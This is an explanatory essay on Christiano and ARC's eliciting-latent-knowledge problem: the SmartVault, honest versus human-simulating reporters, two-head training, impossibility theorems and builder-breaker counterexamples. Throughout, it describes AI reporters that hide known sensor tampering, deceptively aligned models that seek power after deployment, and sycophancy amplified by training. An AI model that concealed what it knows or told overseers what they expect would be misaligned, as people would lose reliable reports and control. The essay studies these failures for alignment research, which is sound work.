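# Honesty as a route to AI alignment: Christiano's honest question-answering and eliciting latent knowledge

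## What would it mean for an AI to answer honestly, and how much of alignment would that solve?

Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training an AI model to report what it knows about the world, including facts its trainers cannot observe. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people want. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem and argued that it may contain much of the difficulty of alignment. They reasoned from an imaginary security system, the SmartVault, and ran no experiments.

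### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is a building that protects a diamond. It has a camera and too many anti-theft devices for the owner to operate well, so an AI operates them. The core of this AI is the predictor, a model that takes in the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People judge whether the forecast footage looks good, and another model learns to imitate their judgments. The AI then searches through many action sequences and carries out the one whose forecast looks best.

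Nothing in this procedure refers to the diamond itself, so actions that swap it for a fake or tamper with the camera can score as well as actions that keep the thief out. Christiano and colleagues think installing more cameras is sensible, but they did not want to rely on it, because a sufficiently capable system might get around any set of sensors and the owner would have to keep adding more to keep up.

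Their alternative is to ask the predictor. If it correctly forecasts what a compromised camera will show, its computation must take the tampering into account somewhere. So they attach a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer is no, the owner can reject the plan without understanding how the tampering works. Christiano had expressed the underlying hope earlier, in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, that an AI would answer questions well by using the same knowledge it uses to do its task well.

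The obvious way to train a reporter is to start with easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can follow its plans and notice any tampering. People label what happened, and the reporter learns to match their labels. The hope is that it will still answer correctly when a stronger AI runs the vault.

### Two reporters with the same training record

To find out whether that hope is safe, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net. This is a diagram of things that can vary, called nodes, joined by arrows that run from influences to what they influence. One node might stand for whether the thief has a key, another for where the diamond is, another for what the camera shows. Each node carries a list of probabilities for its values, given the values of the nodes that point to it (its "parents"). Multiplying these together gives the probability of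 any complete state of affairs:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

Inference means fixing the nodes whose values are known and working out the probabilities of the others. The predictor fixes the early footage and the actions, then infers everything else, including the later footage. The people who label the training data have their own Bayes net, with different nodes. They fix the actions and both the early and later footage, then infer where the diamond is.

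*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* acknowledges that a real network would be messier. But it seeks a training method that works however the model thinks, so one plausible way of thinking that defeats a method is enough to count against it.

Training could produce two different reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's model of the world into human terms. For example, the predictor might have a node for every point in space, recording what is there, while a person has a single node for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks which value of the person's node covers it. The human simulator takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor, runs the *person's* inference on them, and reports what a person would believe after seeing the same evidence.

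Here is how the two would answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" in four cases.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault keeps the thief out | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief tapes a crooked photograph over the lens and takes the diamond | Obviously a photograph | No | No |
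| The thief alters the camera feed without trace and takes the diamond | The diamond | No | Yes |

Training can include cases like those in the top three rows, and there the reporters agree. The bottom row matters because they disagree there. Suppose the owner puts the chance of a theft that leaves no trace at one in a thousand. The footage looks the same whether or not the theft happened, so after watching it the owner is still 99.9 per cent sure that the diamond is safe. The human simulator reports that same confidence. The predictor traces the actions to their consequences and predicts that the diamond is in the thief's pack, and the direct translator reports that it is there.

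Since the reporters agree on every training example, the data cannot favour either. Training may still lean towards the human simulator, mainly because a model that already predicts people has little left to learn to imitate their answers. Asking the model whether it is being honest does not help either. As Scott Alexander points out in *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a model that calculates what the questioner is likely to believe will answer yes.

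### What counts as honest, and what counts as knowing

Honesty here means saying what one believes to be true, while truthfulness means saying what is in fact true, whatever one believes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's instruments. To vary the example, suppose the wind gauge jams at "no wind" during a gale and the AI has no way of telling. If it answers "no wind", it is honest but not truthful. If it answers "strong wind" only because it expects the questioner to like that answer, it is dishonest, though its answer happens to be true. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether language models lie, also separates honesty from accuracy in this way.

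ELK requires the reporter to be honest. If the predictor itself doesn't detect a theft, the reporter has nothing to reveal, so its wrong answer isn't a failure of elicitation.

"Saying what one believes" may still be too weak a definition of honesty. Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward (2026), in *Honesty and Its Limits*, use an old example in which John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend this week. She replies that he has been ill with mononucleosis for two weeks. That is true, and she believes it, but she went on a date with him the night before. Nejati-Mehr and colleagues propose to define an honest act by whether it gives the other person good reason for trust. Mary's reply would also fail ARC's requirement that a model not give an answer it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some other answer, since she could have answered the question directly.

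The word "knows" now carries most of the weight. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) points out that where researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true, the concept of honesty has no operational definition. Christiano and colleagues do not offer a formal definition of knowledge either. They offer informal tests for convicting a model of having known better:

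- The model understands the question. It is enough that it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
- Its answer is plainly wrong, about something concrete that people understand, and the case is a central one and not a borderline one.
- It knows that the answer is wrong. The clearest sign is that it correctly predicts the visible effects of an event while denying that the event took place.

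An appendix tightens the last test by requiring that something in the model's computation reliably track the fact in question (where the diamond is, say), and that this tracking be part of the reason its predictions succeed. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" treats all this as strong evidence of knowledge, not as a definition, and leaves the final verdict to human judgment. The lack of a definition matters little for now, because we can see without one that the human simulator in the bottom row of the table conceals something the predictor has worked out.

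A deeper objection is that there may be no fact for the reporter to be honest about beyond what people would say. Christiano had described the same problem in an earlier blog post, where a commenter argued that people set up the exercise, so any "real" answer is ultimately a human answer. The commenter found it hard to distinguish a model that answers honestly from one that imitates people. Christiano granted that nobody has a precise general definition of answering honestly. But he replied that everyone accepts that people can be mistaken or manipulated, so imitating them must differ from answering honestly. His example was a model that says "No one entered the datacenter" when someone did enter, got control of the drives that held the surveillance logs, and altered them to remove every trace. That answer is wrong whatever one's philosophy of truth, and the error could matter a great deal.

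The commenter then raised a harder case. If the question was about a security breach and only an authorised employee went in, "no one entered" might be a reasonable answer. This is a fair point about language, and I think ARC was right to leave such cases out.

ARC calls the restricted problem "narrow" ELK. It covers questions that already make sense to the person asking, and whose answer would be clear to anyone who understood what had happened. If an AI builds a strawberry atom by atom, narrow ELK does not require it to decide whether the result is really a strawberry. But if someone swaps a chair for an identical one, it would be plainly wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. ARC wants to learn why things look normal. People on camera may look happy because they are living ordinary lives, because they are actors, or because someone has replaced them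 with automata. The reporter has to distinguish the ordinary explanation from the others, but it need not explain the others in detail.

One reason for the restriction to clear questions is that a training strategy that fails on them doesn't need to be tested on murky ones. Christiano and colleagues also think that clear questions might be enough for safety. If the world is going well, it should be obvious that people are alive and healthy, so if that becomes a borderline question, something has already gone wrong.

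### From honest answers to a safe goal

Honest answers about a diamond are a long way from a safe AI, and the report fills the gap with a deliberately silly story. Suppose the most efficient way to train a very intelligent AI is to have it bake cakes, which people score from 1 to 10. The resulting system, Cakey, eventually becomes clever enough to stage a coup and force everyone to rate its cakes 10 for ever. The authors would like to have Cakey's skill and knowledge without Cakey's goal. They sketch four steps:

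1. Search for instructions that would let people, with AI assistants, bake as well as Cakey would have done. The hope is to learn what such an agent knows without training the agent.
2. Use ELK to make those instructions intelligible. The most useful ones may be opaque, such as "run this physics simulation", and people need a way to get from the simulation to things they care about, such as whether anybody in it is alive.
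3. Have people score predicted futures with the help of this knowledge and the honest answers. They would favour futures that keep humans safe, keep options open and leave the large decisions to later generations.
4. Train a model to reproduce their scores, and use it as the reward for a new AI, "Hopefully-Aligned-Cakey".

After working through the more obvious ways each step might fail, the authors came to believe that ELK contains much of the difficulty of the whole plan. This is a considered guess that nobody has proved.

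The scoring step looks like the weak point, because people today cannot evaluate a distant future full of things they have no concepts for, and narrow ELK will not supply those concepts. The report's answer is a form of indirect normativity, which means specifying a goal through a procedure for working it out instead of stating it directly. A person compares the versions of themselves that might exist in 24 hours, depending on what the AI does. For example, one version might have eaten and another missed a meal. The person chooses the version they would most trust to decide next. That version chooses another delegate, and so on down a long chain, and the AI picks the action that the last delegate would like best.

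Each link in the chain depends only on mundane facts: whether this person is safe, and whether they are who they appear to be. The AI has to keep people safe and gain enough influence to act on their conclusions when they reach them, but it does not have to foresee what the last delegate will value. This assumes that protecting people takes fairly few resources, even for an AI competing with less scrupulous ones, and that people reason tolerably well from day to day. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" presents the scheme as an illustration of how narrow ELK might suffice, and as one that needs more work.

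Manipulation is the most awkward case for honest question-answering. Imagine that a brilliant marketer shows someone a ten-second advertisement, and five years later the person sincerely decides to devote their life to making paperclips. No single day in between looks wrong, so an honest AI has nothing to flag. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests comparing that person with the versions of them who saw other advertisements. Nearly all of those versions would think the paperclip plan was a poor one, so we should give little weight to the judgment of the one who chose it. But the comparison requires the AI to answer questions about what would have happened otherwise, and the paper suggests this could well remain an open problem even after someone solves narrow ELK.

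### Why honest answers might not be enough

ARC's plan treats honest answers as information that people use to choose a goal. The people and the scoring procedure have to supply whatever else is needed to make the AI good. Some writers come close to claiming that an honest AI is automatically a good one, and Nejati-Mehr and colleagues object that honesty is only one desirable value among many. That objection does not defeat ARC's argument, which makes no such claim.

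A more serious problem, which Christiano and colleagues concede, is that even perfect execution of all four steps would not remove the danger. The last step trains a new AI, and training shows only how that AI behaves during training. It might score well there because it is "deceptively aligned", meaning that it pursues the reward while people are training it and seeks power once they deploy it. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that techniques for solving ELK, which did not yet exist, would help here too, since both problems require a way to prefer an honest model over another that performs equally well in training.

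Even a direct translator might fail to report a theft. In *Is ELK enough?*, Adam Shimi (2022) imagines a plan that takes over every sensor and feeds it exactly what it would have recorded if the AI had done nothing. From then on the real diamond has no effect on the footage, so an economical predictor might stop modeling it and reuse its "diamond" variable for the diamond in the fake feed. The direct translator would then answer "yes" even if someone had stolen the real diamond, because the predictor would no longer represent whether it was still there.

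One can solve this problem by asking whether anything has tampered with the sensors, since the predictor must have registered that in order to take its shortcut. Shimi's next plan builds a second AI, smarter than the predictor. The predictor cannot tell what this AI will do, only that the footage will look normal, much as a novice playing Magnus Carlsen can predict the loss but not the moves. The question about tampering may now fail too, and the owner has to think to ask whether the plan creates an AI that *could* tamper. Shimi does not claim that the problem is insoluble, since each plan has some question that exposes it, but worries that nobody can list all the questions in advance.

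In the comments, a reader objected that ELK promises only what the model knows, and that an AI cannot exploit a fact it does not have. The discussion then turned to the planner, which comes up with the actions. If the planner is separate from the predictor, it may know why it chose a plan whose real effects the predictor cannot detect. Shimi accepted that the post amounts to a hardness result for cases where the reporter has no access to the planner. That seems right to me, and it makes the argument narrower than its title suggests. ARC's SmartVault uses a plain search over actions, which has no hidden knowledge. According to a footnote in the ARC report, if the search relied on further learned models, ELK would matter for each of them. Still, access to the planner's knowledge is a condition on the whole approach, because an honest predictor is of limited use if nobody can question the planner.

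Soares (2022), in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, doubts that honesty would last. Soares expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new domains but its good behaviour does not. The new abilities might come from the AI's own thinking rather than from training, much as human technology came from culture rather than genes. The reporter would then face concepts it had never learned to translate. If it somehow kept up, it would itself be a powerful system, and people would again have to solve the original problem of keeping such a system truthful.

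Christiano replied that ARC already looks for models whose abilities would reach far beyond their training, including ones that search for new strategies or redesign their own thinking. He said ARC had found real difficulties there but no clear dealbreaker. He asked for a description of what the AI would be computing when the reporter could no longer interpret it. In his post, Soares argues by analogy with evolution and does not give such a description. Its absence leaves the size of the danger unsettled, but is little evidence that the danger is small.

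## Why can training on correct answers fail to produce honesty, and what repair did Christiano propose?

The "naive strategy", as Christiano called it, is to train a model on questions that people can answer reliably and hope that it stays honest on harder ones. After seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers, he had the impression that many optimists among them expected some version of this to work, because reporting its beliefs seemed a natural thing for a smart enough model to learn. In 2021 he gave two reasons why the model might become a human simulator instead and proposed a training method meant to remove both.

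### Why imitation may win

The human simulator may be simpler than the direct translator, and training tends to favour simple models. A good world model already predicts people's answers, so the human simulator only has to output those predictions. The direct translator needs rules for putting the contents of the world model into words, and the meanings of words are too detailed for a short formula to capture.

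Evan Hubinger (2021), who worked on the problem with Christiano, examined this reasoning in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. A world model that contains people must also contain much of what they know about language, and the direct translator might reuse that knowledge. Hubinger thought this could very plausibly close the gap in complexity, but described two cases in which it would not. If the model represents people neuron by neuron, the translator can't easily read off what their words mean. If it represents human reasoning at a higher level, it will include human biases, which the translator may copy. The simplicity argument therefore depends on how a particular network represents people.

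Training can also fail because the people labelling the data make mistakes. The human simulator reproduces those mistakes and so fits the training data perfectly, while the direct translator contradicts every mistaken label. Even if training starts out favouring honesty, that preference is fixed, while the direct translator's penalty grows as more data brings more mistaken labels. For example, if the direct translator starts out a thousand times likelier than the human simulator and each mistaken label halves those odds, ten mistakes erase the advantage.

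Language models already pick up predictable mistakes from the people who rate them. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers fit a reward to people's choices between answers and then train the model to earn that reward. They looked at how often a model agrees with a user's false belief. Let p be the share of the original model's answers to a question that agree. For an idealised form of the training, they proved that

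change in the share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here m₁ and m₀ are the average weights that training gives to agreeing and to correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. The weight of an answer grows exponentially with its reward. If 30 per cent of the answers agree at first and agreeing answers carry twice the weight of correcting ones, the share that agree rises to 46 per cent. A model that nearly always corrects the user hardly changes, because p(1 − p) is close to zero.

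Shapira and colleagues traced the gap in reward to raters who prefer agreement. Such gaps were common in their experiments and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration. This is good evidence that training can amplify a bias in the labels. It does not show that the model simulates its raters, since a crude habit of agreeing would produce the same results.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

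Friedl and colleagues formalized the worry about labels using causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added nodes for an agent's decisions and its reward. In one of their examples, an AI learns to say whether pieces of code are correct, and a human engineer marks its answers. Y is the true state of the code, E is the engineer's verdict and D is the AI's answer. The AI gets a reward of 1 if D matches E, and 0 otherwise. A "robustly capable" agent picks the answers with the highest expected reward, however the circumstances change.

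If the engineer is never wrong, this reward encourages honesty. The AI does best by giving the answer it thinks is most likely to be true, just as a football referee does best by making honest calls when a perfect video replay checks each one.

Random slips need not spoil this. If the engineer mislabels one program in twenty at random, the likeliest label for any given program is still the right one. But suppose the engineer always passes code that contains a certain subtle flaw. The AI can learn that pattern, and for such code the likeliest verdict is "correct" even though the likeliest truth is "faulty". Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable when, given what the agent observes,

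the most probable value of E ≠ the most probable value of Y

Their theorem is that if the evaluator E makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. Reward depends on matching E, so a robustly capable agent does so. An earlier theorem implies that such an agent must also have learned how its environment works, so where E is mistaken, the agent believes the true value of Y but gives a different answer. The earlier theorem holds for almost all environments of a restricted kind, in which the agent's answer affects nothing except its own reward.

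Much of the result follows from the definition of "robustly capable", because an agent that told the truth where the engineer was predictably wrong would lose reward and so would not qualify. Actual training can stop short of maximum reward. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) point out in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoids some, but not all, of the weaker model's errors.

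The theorem behind the paper's title concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. In training, an agent that says what is most probably true then scores the same as a simulator, which says what the evaluator will conclude, as with the two reporters in the SmartVault. So if a training strategy doesn't favor one agent over another when both are robustly capable in training, it may produce the simulator.

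Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two agents if, as far as the developers know, it could produce either. The theorem shows only that developers using such a strategy cannot rule out the simulator. It does not give the probability of a simulator, and would hold whether one appeared once in a billion runs or in every run.

The proof also leaves out any strategy that favours some capable agents over others. The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. But a learning algorithm that depends only on behaviour can still favour one kind of model, such as simpler models, and the proof does not cover such an algorithm if the developers know which kind it favours.

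The paper also assumes that the AI and its developers divide the world into the same variables. This rules out ontology mismatch, where the AI's concepts do not line up with human ones. The assumption strengthens the negative result, because honesty is not guaranteed even when no translation between concepts is needed. But it also means that the theorems do not address the simplicity argument, which depends on how much complexity translation adds. Christiano's repair tries to change that amount so that training favors honesty.

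### Two heads and one world model

Christiano measured simplicity in bits. If a component takes k bits to specify, its prior probability is 2⁻ᵏ, so every extra bit halves the chance that training will find it. For illustration, he supposed that the world model takes N = 1 trillion bits. The direct translator, which translates the world model honestly, takes N + 10,000 bits in total, while the human simulator, which looks up what a person would say, takes only N + 1,000. The simulator is therefore 9,000 bits simpler and has the higher prior probability.

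The first step of the repair is to train one model with two heads, meaning two final components that each turn the same world model into an answer. One head answers honestly and the other imitates people. Training fills in the model in two stages:

1. It specifies both heads and half of the world model, leaving out all the facts about how people answer questions.
2. It fills in the rest, including the people, on the condition that the two heads agree on the training set.

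One can picture the second stage as drawing possible worlds at random and discarding each one in which the heads disagree. On a training set with correct labels, they agree only if the people in the model use language correctly. Christiano assumed that random people would do so about as rarely as a random head would translate correctly, which is once in 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ draws. Discarding the failures makes each surviving world 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ times likelier, and so takes 10,000 bits off its cost:

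- First stage: N/2 + 10,000 + 1,000
- Second stage: N/2 − 10,000
- Total: N + 1,000

Normally a model learns about people and gets the meaning of language from them. Christiano's proposal specifies the meaning of language first. This takes extra information, but it also narrows down what people are like, so the model needs correspondingly less information to describe them. Two heads that both imitate human answers would get no such reduction, because they agree whatever people are like.

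A reader thought the saving should be 9,000 bits, the difference between the heads, which would have left honesty at a disadvantage. Christiano replied that the saving depends on how rarely a random person would answer correctly, not on how many bits it takes to look up that person's answer.

Even so, N + 1,000 only ties with plain imitation. Christiano doubted that the method could do better, because a model can always make the heads agree by building a copy of one into the other. The search also takes a lot of computation, since for each candidate first stage the trainer has to estimate how rarely the heads would agree. Christiano hoped to approximate this by alternating small updates to the two sets of parameters, much as developers train a pair of competing networks.

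### Breaking the tie with better labels

The second step adds a more careful way of labelling. In the simple process, a person answers a question about what is happening. In the careful process, people also consult recordings, other witnesses and AI assistants before answering. The trainers assemble a small dataset on which the simple process is right, and a large one that also includes some cases where the careful process caught its mistakes. The two heads must agree on the small dataset, but the first head, which will give the final answers, must fit the large one.

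Suppose the model would need 2,000 bits to imitate the careful process. The possible pairs then cost as follows.

| First head | Second head | Bits for the heads | Bits saved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Imitates simple process | 11,000 | 10,000 | N + 1,000 |
| Honest | Imitates careful process | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Honest | Honest | 10,000 | 0 | N + 10,000 |
| Imitates careful process | Imitates careful process | 2,000 | 0 | N + 2,000 |
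| Imitates careful process | Honest | 12,000 | 10,000 | N + 2,000 |
| Imitates careful process | Imitates simple process | At least 2,000 | Under 1,000 | Over N + 1,000 |
| Imitates simple process | Any | – | – | Does not fit the large dataset |

The top row requires the fewest bits, 1,000 fewer than a model that simply imitates the careful process. Better labels alone would not have produced honesty. With a single head, imitating the careful process would require N + 2,000 bits and honesty would require N + 10,000, so the model would learn to imitate the better labels.

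The result depends on several assumptions, which Christiano called "somewhat-heroic":

- The careful process must be harder to imitate than the simple one. Christiano's best reason was that a model cannot easily simulate AI assistants as large as itself. His main worry was that imitating the simple process efficiently might take equally complicated tricks.
- The small dataset must be rich enough for agreement on it to recover all 10,000 bits.
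- Agreement between the two imitators must be fairly unsurprising. Otherwise the pair that imitates both processes gets a discount of its own and could win.
- The honest head must fit every label. If it contradicts enough of them, its advantage in bits is worthless.

Harris and colleagues tested a loosely related use of unequal labels on small language models. They described the evaluator in each training prompt, then described a stricter one after training. In one experiment, a model judged whether a user had added two single-digit numbers correctly. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong sum and between 0.5 and 1.5 points for approving one, depending on how suggestible the evaluator in the prompt was. When the prompt after training described an evaluator with no suggestibility, the model's false-positive rate was 22 per cent, compared with 48 per cent for a model trained on the same rewards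 without descriptions. The method failed in three of nine runs.

A model can sometimes extrapolate from lax evaluators to a strict one that was not in its training. But it may do so by simulating the strict evaluator, which is the solution Christiano wanted to put at a disadvantage. People can also describe a perfect evaluator for addition, because they know the answers.

### Avoiding labels the model knows to be wrong

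Perfect labels are out of reach, so the third step aims for labels with no errors that the model can identify. For example, a person counting the chairs in a room might miss one hidden behind another. If the model does not know about the hidden chair either, training on the mistaken label does not favor imitation over honesty. The danger comes from errors that the model understands, which are close to what Friedl and colleagues later called learnable mistakes.

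Christiano therefore proposed that, instead of being trained to copy people's answers, the model would produce pairs of answers, and people would give a verdict only when they were confident that one was better. This method does harm only when people confidently reject a good answer from the model. Before judging, they can ask the model to explain how they might be mistaken. They need only recognise the explanation as plausible and withhold their verdict, without working out the error themselves.

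This training would not penalise a model that learned to invent plausible stories about human error. Christiano replied that it would not reward the stories either, so the first two steps could still be enough to favour honesty. He also suggested not collecting data in situations where a capable adversary is trying to mislead people. He called all this a set of hopeful ideas without a clean proposal, and this part of the repair remains much vaguer than the arithmetic that depends on it.

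### How the two-head method fails

Hubinger tested the first step as a contest between a defender and an attacker. The defender proposes a training method and an honest model that should do well under it, and the attacker looks for a dishonest model that takes fewer bits to specify. The two-stage method counts the bits needed to state a condition on the model's second stage, but not the bits needed to satisfy it. A dishonest model can exploit this by choosing its own condition.

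For example, a human simulator could require its world model to predict one part of every training input from another, such as the end of each video from its beginning. This condition takes few bits to state and determines much of the world model, probably including how people use language. An honest model can add the same condition, but then agreement between its heads provides little further information about language, and the model cannot recover the 10,000 bits it used for translation. Hubinger considered this attack essentially fatal to the original version.

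The defender can respond by checking the condition on all possible inputs, not just the training data. The attacker would then have to specify which inputs are realistic, which might take as many bits as the world model. But an honest head should disagree with people on questions they would get wrong, so the heads need to agree only where people ought to understand the question. The second stage can exploit this by filling the world with people who understand nothing. The heads then never have to agree, so the condition is easy to satisfy and saves almost no bits. Hubinger named this the "rocks for brains" problem and judged it essentially fatal to the amended version. Picking out a large class of basic facts without referring to the model's picture of people would avoid the problem, and Hubinger did not think this especially difficult.

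Three other problems have partial patches:

- The honest model has to specify which of its parts belong in which stage, and that may cost bits. A network that could grow freely, with a penalty proportional to its size, might avoid the cost.
- A dishonest model can require its world model to be logically consistent. An honest one can require this too, but the saving may overlap with the saving from agreement. Imposing the conditions one after another might help.
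- The second stage can invent people who never do anything complicated, such as choosing to live for a million years, so that it need not specify what they would then say. Christiano had suggested holding the honest head fixed while training enforces agreement. Hubinger worked out a version that gives the honest model a factor-of-two advantage against this attack, which may be too small.

A reader objected in the comments that an open question may have many true answers, and that choosing the one a person would want requires a model of what people value. If the honest head must choose as people do, it has to do something very close to predicting them. Christiano proposed requiring only that the heads avoid clearly worse answers, and using a debate that draws on the model's honest answers to closed questions to decide what is useful. The reader replied that this moves the problem to the judge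 of the debate, who might also be a simulator.

When Christiano published the proposal, he thought almost all of its details were fairly unlikely to hold up in the long term, though he felt he had learned something about each step. In his next post he wrote that he did not think he had succeeded, but was reasonably optimistic that some approach could deal with both the simplicity of imitation and the mistakes in the labels. By the time of the exchange about open questions, he thought other problems mattered more because they were very likely to sink the whole family of approaches.

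## Why did ARC judge that none of the proposed training strategies works in every case?

ARC tested training strategies by playing a game on paper. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" looks for a case in which it would go wrong. Christiano and colleagues describe a round like this:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker describes a way the predictor and the people might think, such as the two Bayes nets in the SmartVault.
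3. The builder says what an honest reporter would do in that case.
4. The breaker describes a dishonest reporter that the strategy could produce instead.
5. The builder can press for details and try to show that the case makes no sense, or that training would find the honest reporter after all.

The breaker needs a new case if the builder's objection succeeds; otherwise the builder needs a new strategy. The moves are informal, but each side must be able to make its move precise when challenged. ARC's verdict therefore rests on argument. For each strategy, it found a plausible case in which the strategy fails, but it did not prove that no strategy can work.

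ARC rejects a strategy if it finds one such case, however unlikely. Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they feared that a method that works on AI of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to find another. They also thought it would speed up the research, since they could try many strategies on paper in the time it takes to build and test one. But ARC may reject a strategy that would work on every system anyone builds. ARC conceded in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that the failures it describes may never come up in practice.

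ARC also required a strategy to be competitive, meaning that it adds little to the computation needed to train the predictor. Otherwise, developers who skipped it would have an advantage. Several of the counterexamples depend on this limit.

### Better data

The simplest strategy failed because the people labeling the data knew only what they could infer from the footage and the actions. The builder can instead rely on someone who knows more, a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels what really happened.

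Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42, and exploits flaw 9. An observer checks for flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that imitates the observer gives the wrong answer, while the direct translator gives the right one if the predictor has detected the tampering.

The breaker replies with a reporter that reasons in human concepts but more thoroughly than any one person. It checks for all hundred flaws, so it catches number 9. It errs only when the predictor has also missed the tampering, and the direct translator errs in those cases too, so the new labels can't distinguish the two. Later, the SmartVault's AI might corrupt the camera's memory through an effect in its transistors that no person understands. The thorough reporter would miss this because no human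 concept corresponds to it.

So the builder tries to improve the operator's understanding by having AI assistants run experiments, suggest hypotheses and explain the results. The better-informed operator then labels more sophisticated tricks. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and capable. Even so, gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a network little by little to reduce its errors, may acquire some knowledge with much less compute than any process that must also produce explanations. For example, a successor to AlphaFold, the program that predicts the shapes of proteins, might take far less compute to train than a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The predictor would then have knowledge that the assistants could not teach within a competitive compute budget.

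This is a guess about the resources that learning requires. A builder could refute it by showing that people doing science can learn anything gradient descent can, using similar resources, but ARC did not see how to show that.

The builder's last data-based attempt is to have people adopt whatever picture of the world predicts best. In a speculative method called imitative generalisation, a model learns how people would forecast events if they accepted a given change to their beliefs. A search then looks for the change that makes their forecasts most accurate. If this works, people end up with a picture as good as the predictor's. But the best picture may have no concept of a "diamond" or a "robber", a problem called ontology mismatch. People who adopted it could forecast the footage and still have no way to say where the diamond was.

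ARC's worked example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell comes alive if it has three. All other cells are dead at the next step. In the example, people living in this world never see individual cells, only how many are alive in each large block. They have learned to talk about objects, including a kind they call a D, which has size 5 and moves diagonally. They can therefore predict that a D at position (4, 10) at step 30 will be at (5, 11) at step 34.

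The predictor models only the cells and the rules, and doesn't represent a D as an object. To answer questions about Ds, the direct translator needs a dictionary that gives the pattern of cells for each kind of object. The human simulator can do without one because it works out which objects people would infer from the predicted counts.

People might study the predictor, notice the five-cell pattern and recognise it as a D. Christiano and colleagues think something like this could happen, but they want a procedure for recognising the right dictionary in *any* model. Without one, they would have to go back to training a reporter on labels, which may again produce a human simulator.

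One could also restrict the AI to thinking in human concepts from the start. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Prizes for ELK proposals* explained that ARC was not looking for this kind of solution because the model might predict less well, and an unrestricted model would then outcompete it.

Christiano and colleagues worried more about messy mismatches between human and AI concepts than about clean ones, because researchers looking inside language models could recognise some of the structure but not much of the rest. Christiano's team did not expect a clean mismatch, in which people think in objects and the AI in atoms. They could not say whether severe mismatches made up 50 per cent or 5 per cent of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

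### Penalising the human simulator

After these failures, ARC shifted its focus from the reporter's answers to how the reporter computes them. A regulariser adds a penalty to the training objective, and if the labels contain no errors, the penalty determines which reporter training selects. The impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues does not rule out this approach.

**Complexity.** To answer even one question, the human simulator needs the whole human picture of the world. The direct translator needs only the dictionary, so a penalty on complexity might favour it. (In Christiano's earlier calculation, the simulator borrowed the predictor's model of people. Here it has to carry its own.)

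The breaker makes the predictor bigger, which can lengthen the dictionary without any obvious limit but doesn't affect the simulator, whose size depends only on how people think. In the Game of Life, if each object were a pattern of a million cells, the dictionary would have to record every cell, while the rules people use for the objects would grow much more slowly. Christiano and colleagues admit that physical examples cannot grow forever, but they think other kinds of mismatch could have the same effect.

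**Computation time.** Looking up an answer should be quicker than inferring from the footage what caused it. But if the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, even a simple answer may require consulting many of them, while the simulator's work need not increase with the predictor's size.

The builder can reply that some questions are so hard that more reasoning always helps, and that the direct translator can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done. The breaker must therefore assume that the training questions are easy enough for human-style reasoning to get them all right with little compute. Hard questions exist, but many of them don't help the builder. For instance, both the simulator and the translator might fail on an encrypted message. ARC considered this counterexample much weaker than the earlier ones, because someone might still find a dataset that is hard for the simulator and easy for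 the translator.

The builder can penalize the reporter for relying on variables that the predictor computes late, or "downstream". The predictor works out what happens before it works out what the camera will show, and the human simulator needs the footage, which comes at the very end. The penalty counts all the computation behind each value the reporter reads, as well as the reporter's own computation, so the reporter can't reduce the penalty by reading the raw inputs and redoing the predictor's work.

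Suppose a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves, and the screen later rips. The direct translator can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The human simulator must wait until the predictor has also worked out whether the screen will rip, because that determines what a person would believe. The human simulator therefore needs more computation, so training that penalizes computation favors the direct translator in this case.

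The breaker changes the robber's plan. The robber now tampers with the camera first, so that it will show the diamond whatever happens, and then steals the diamond only if nobody can notice. At the moment of tampering, people are already certain to think the diamond is safe, though it may still be stolen. A dishonest reporter can use the rule "stop and answer yes as soon as either the diamond is sure to be there or people are sure to believe it is". It can then stop at the tampering, while the honest reporter has to read on and use more computation. If that rule ever saves computation on the training data, the reporter may learn it in training.

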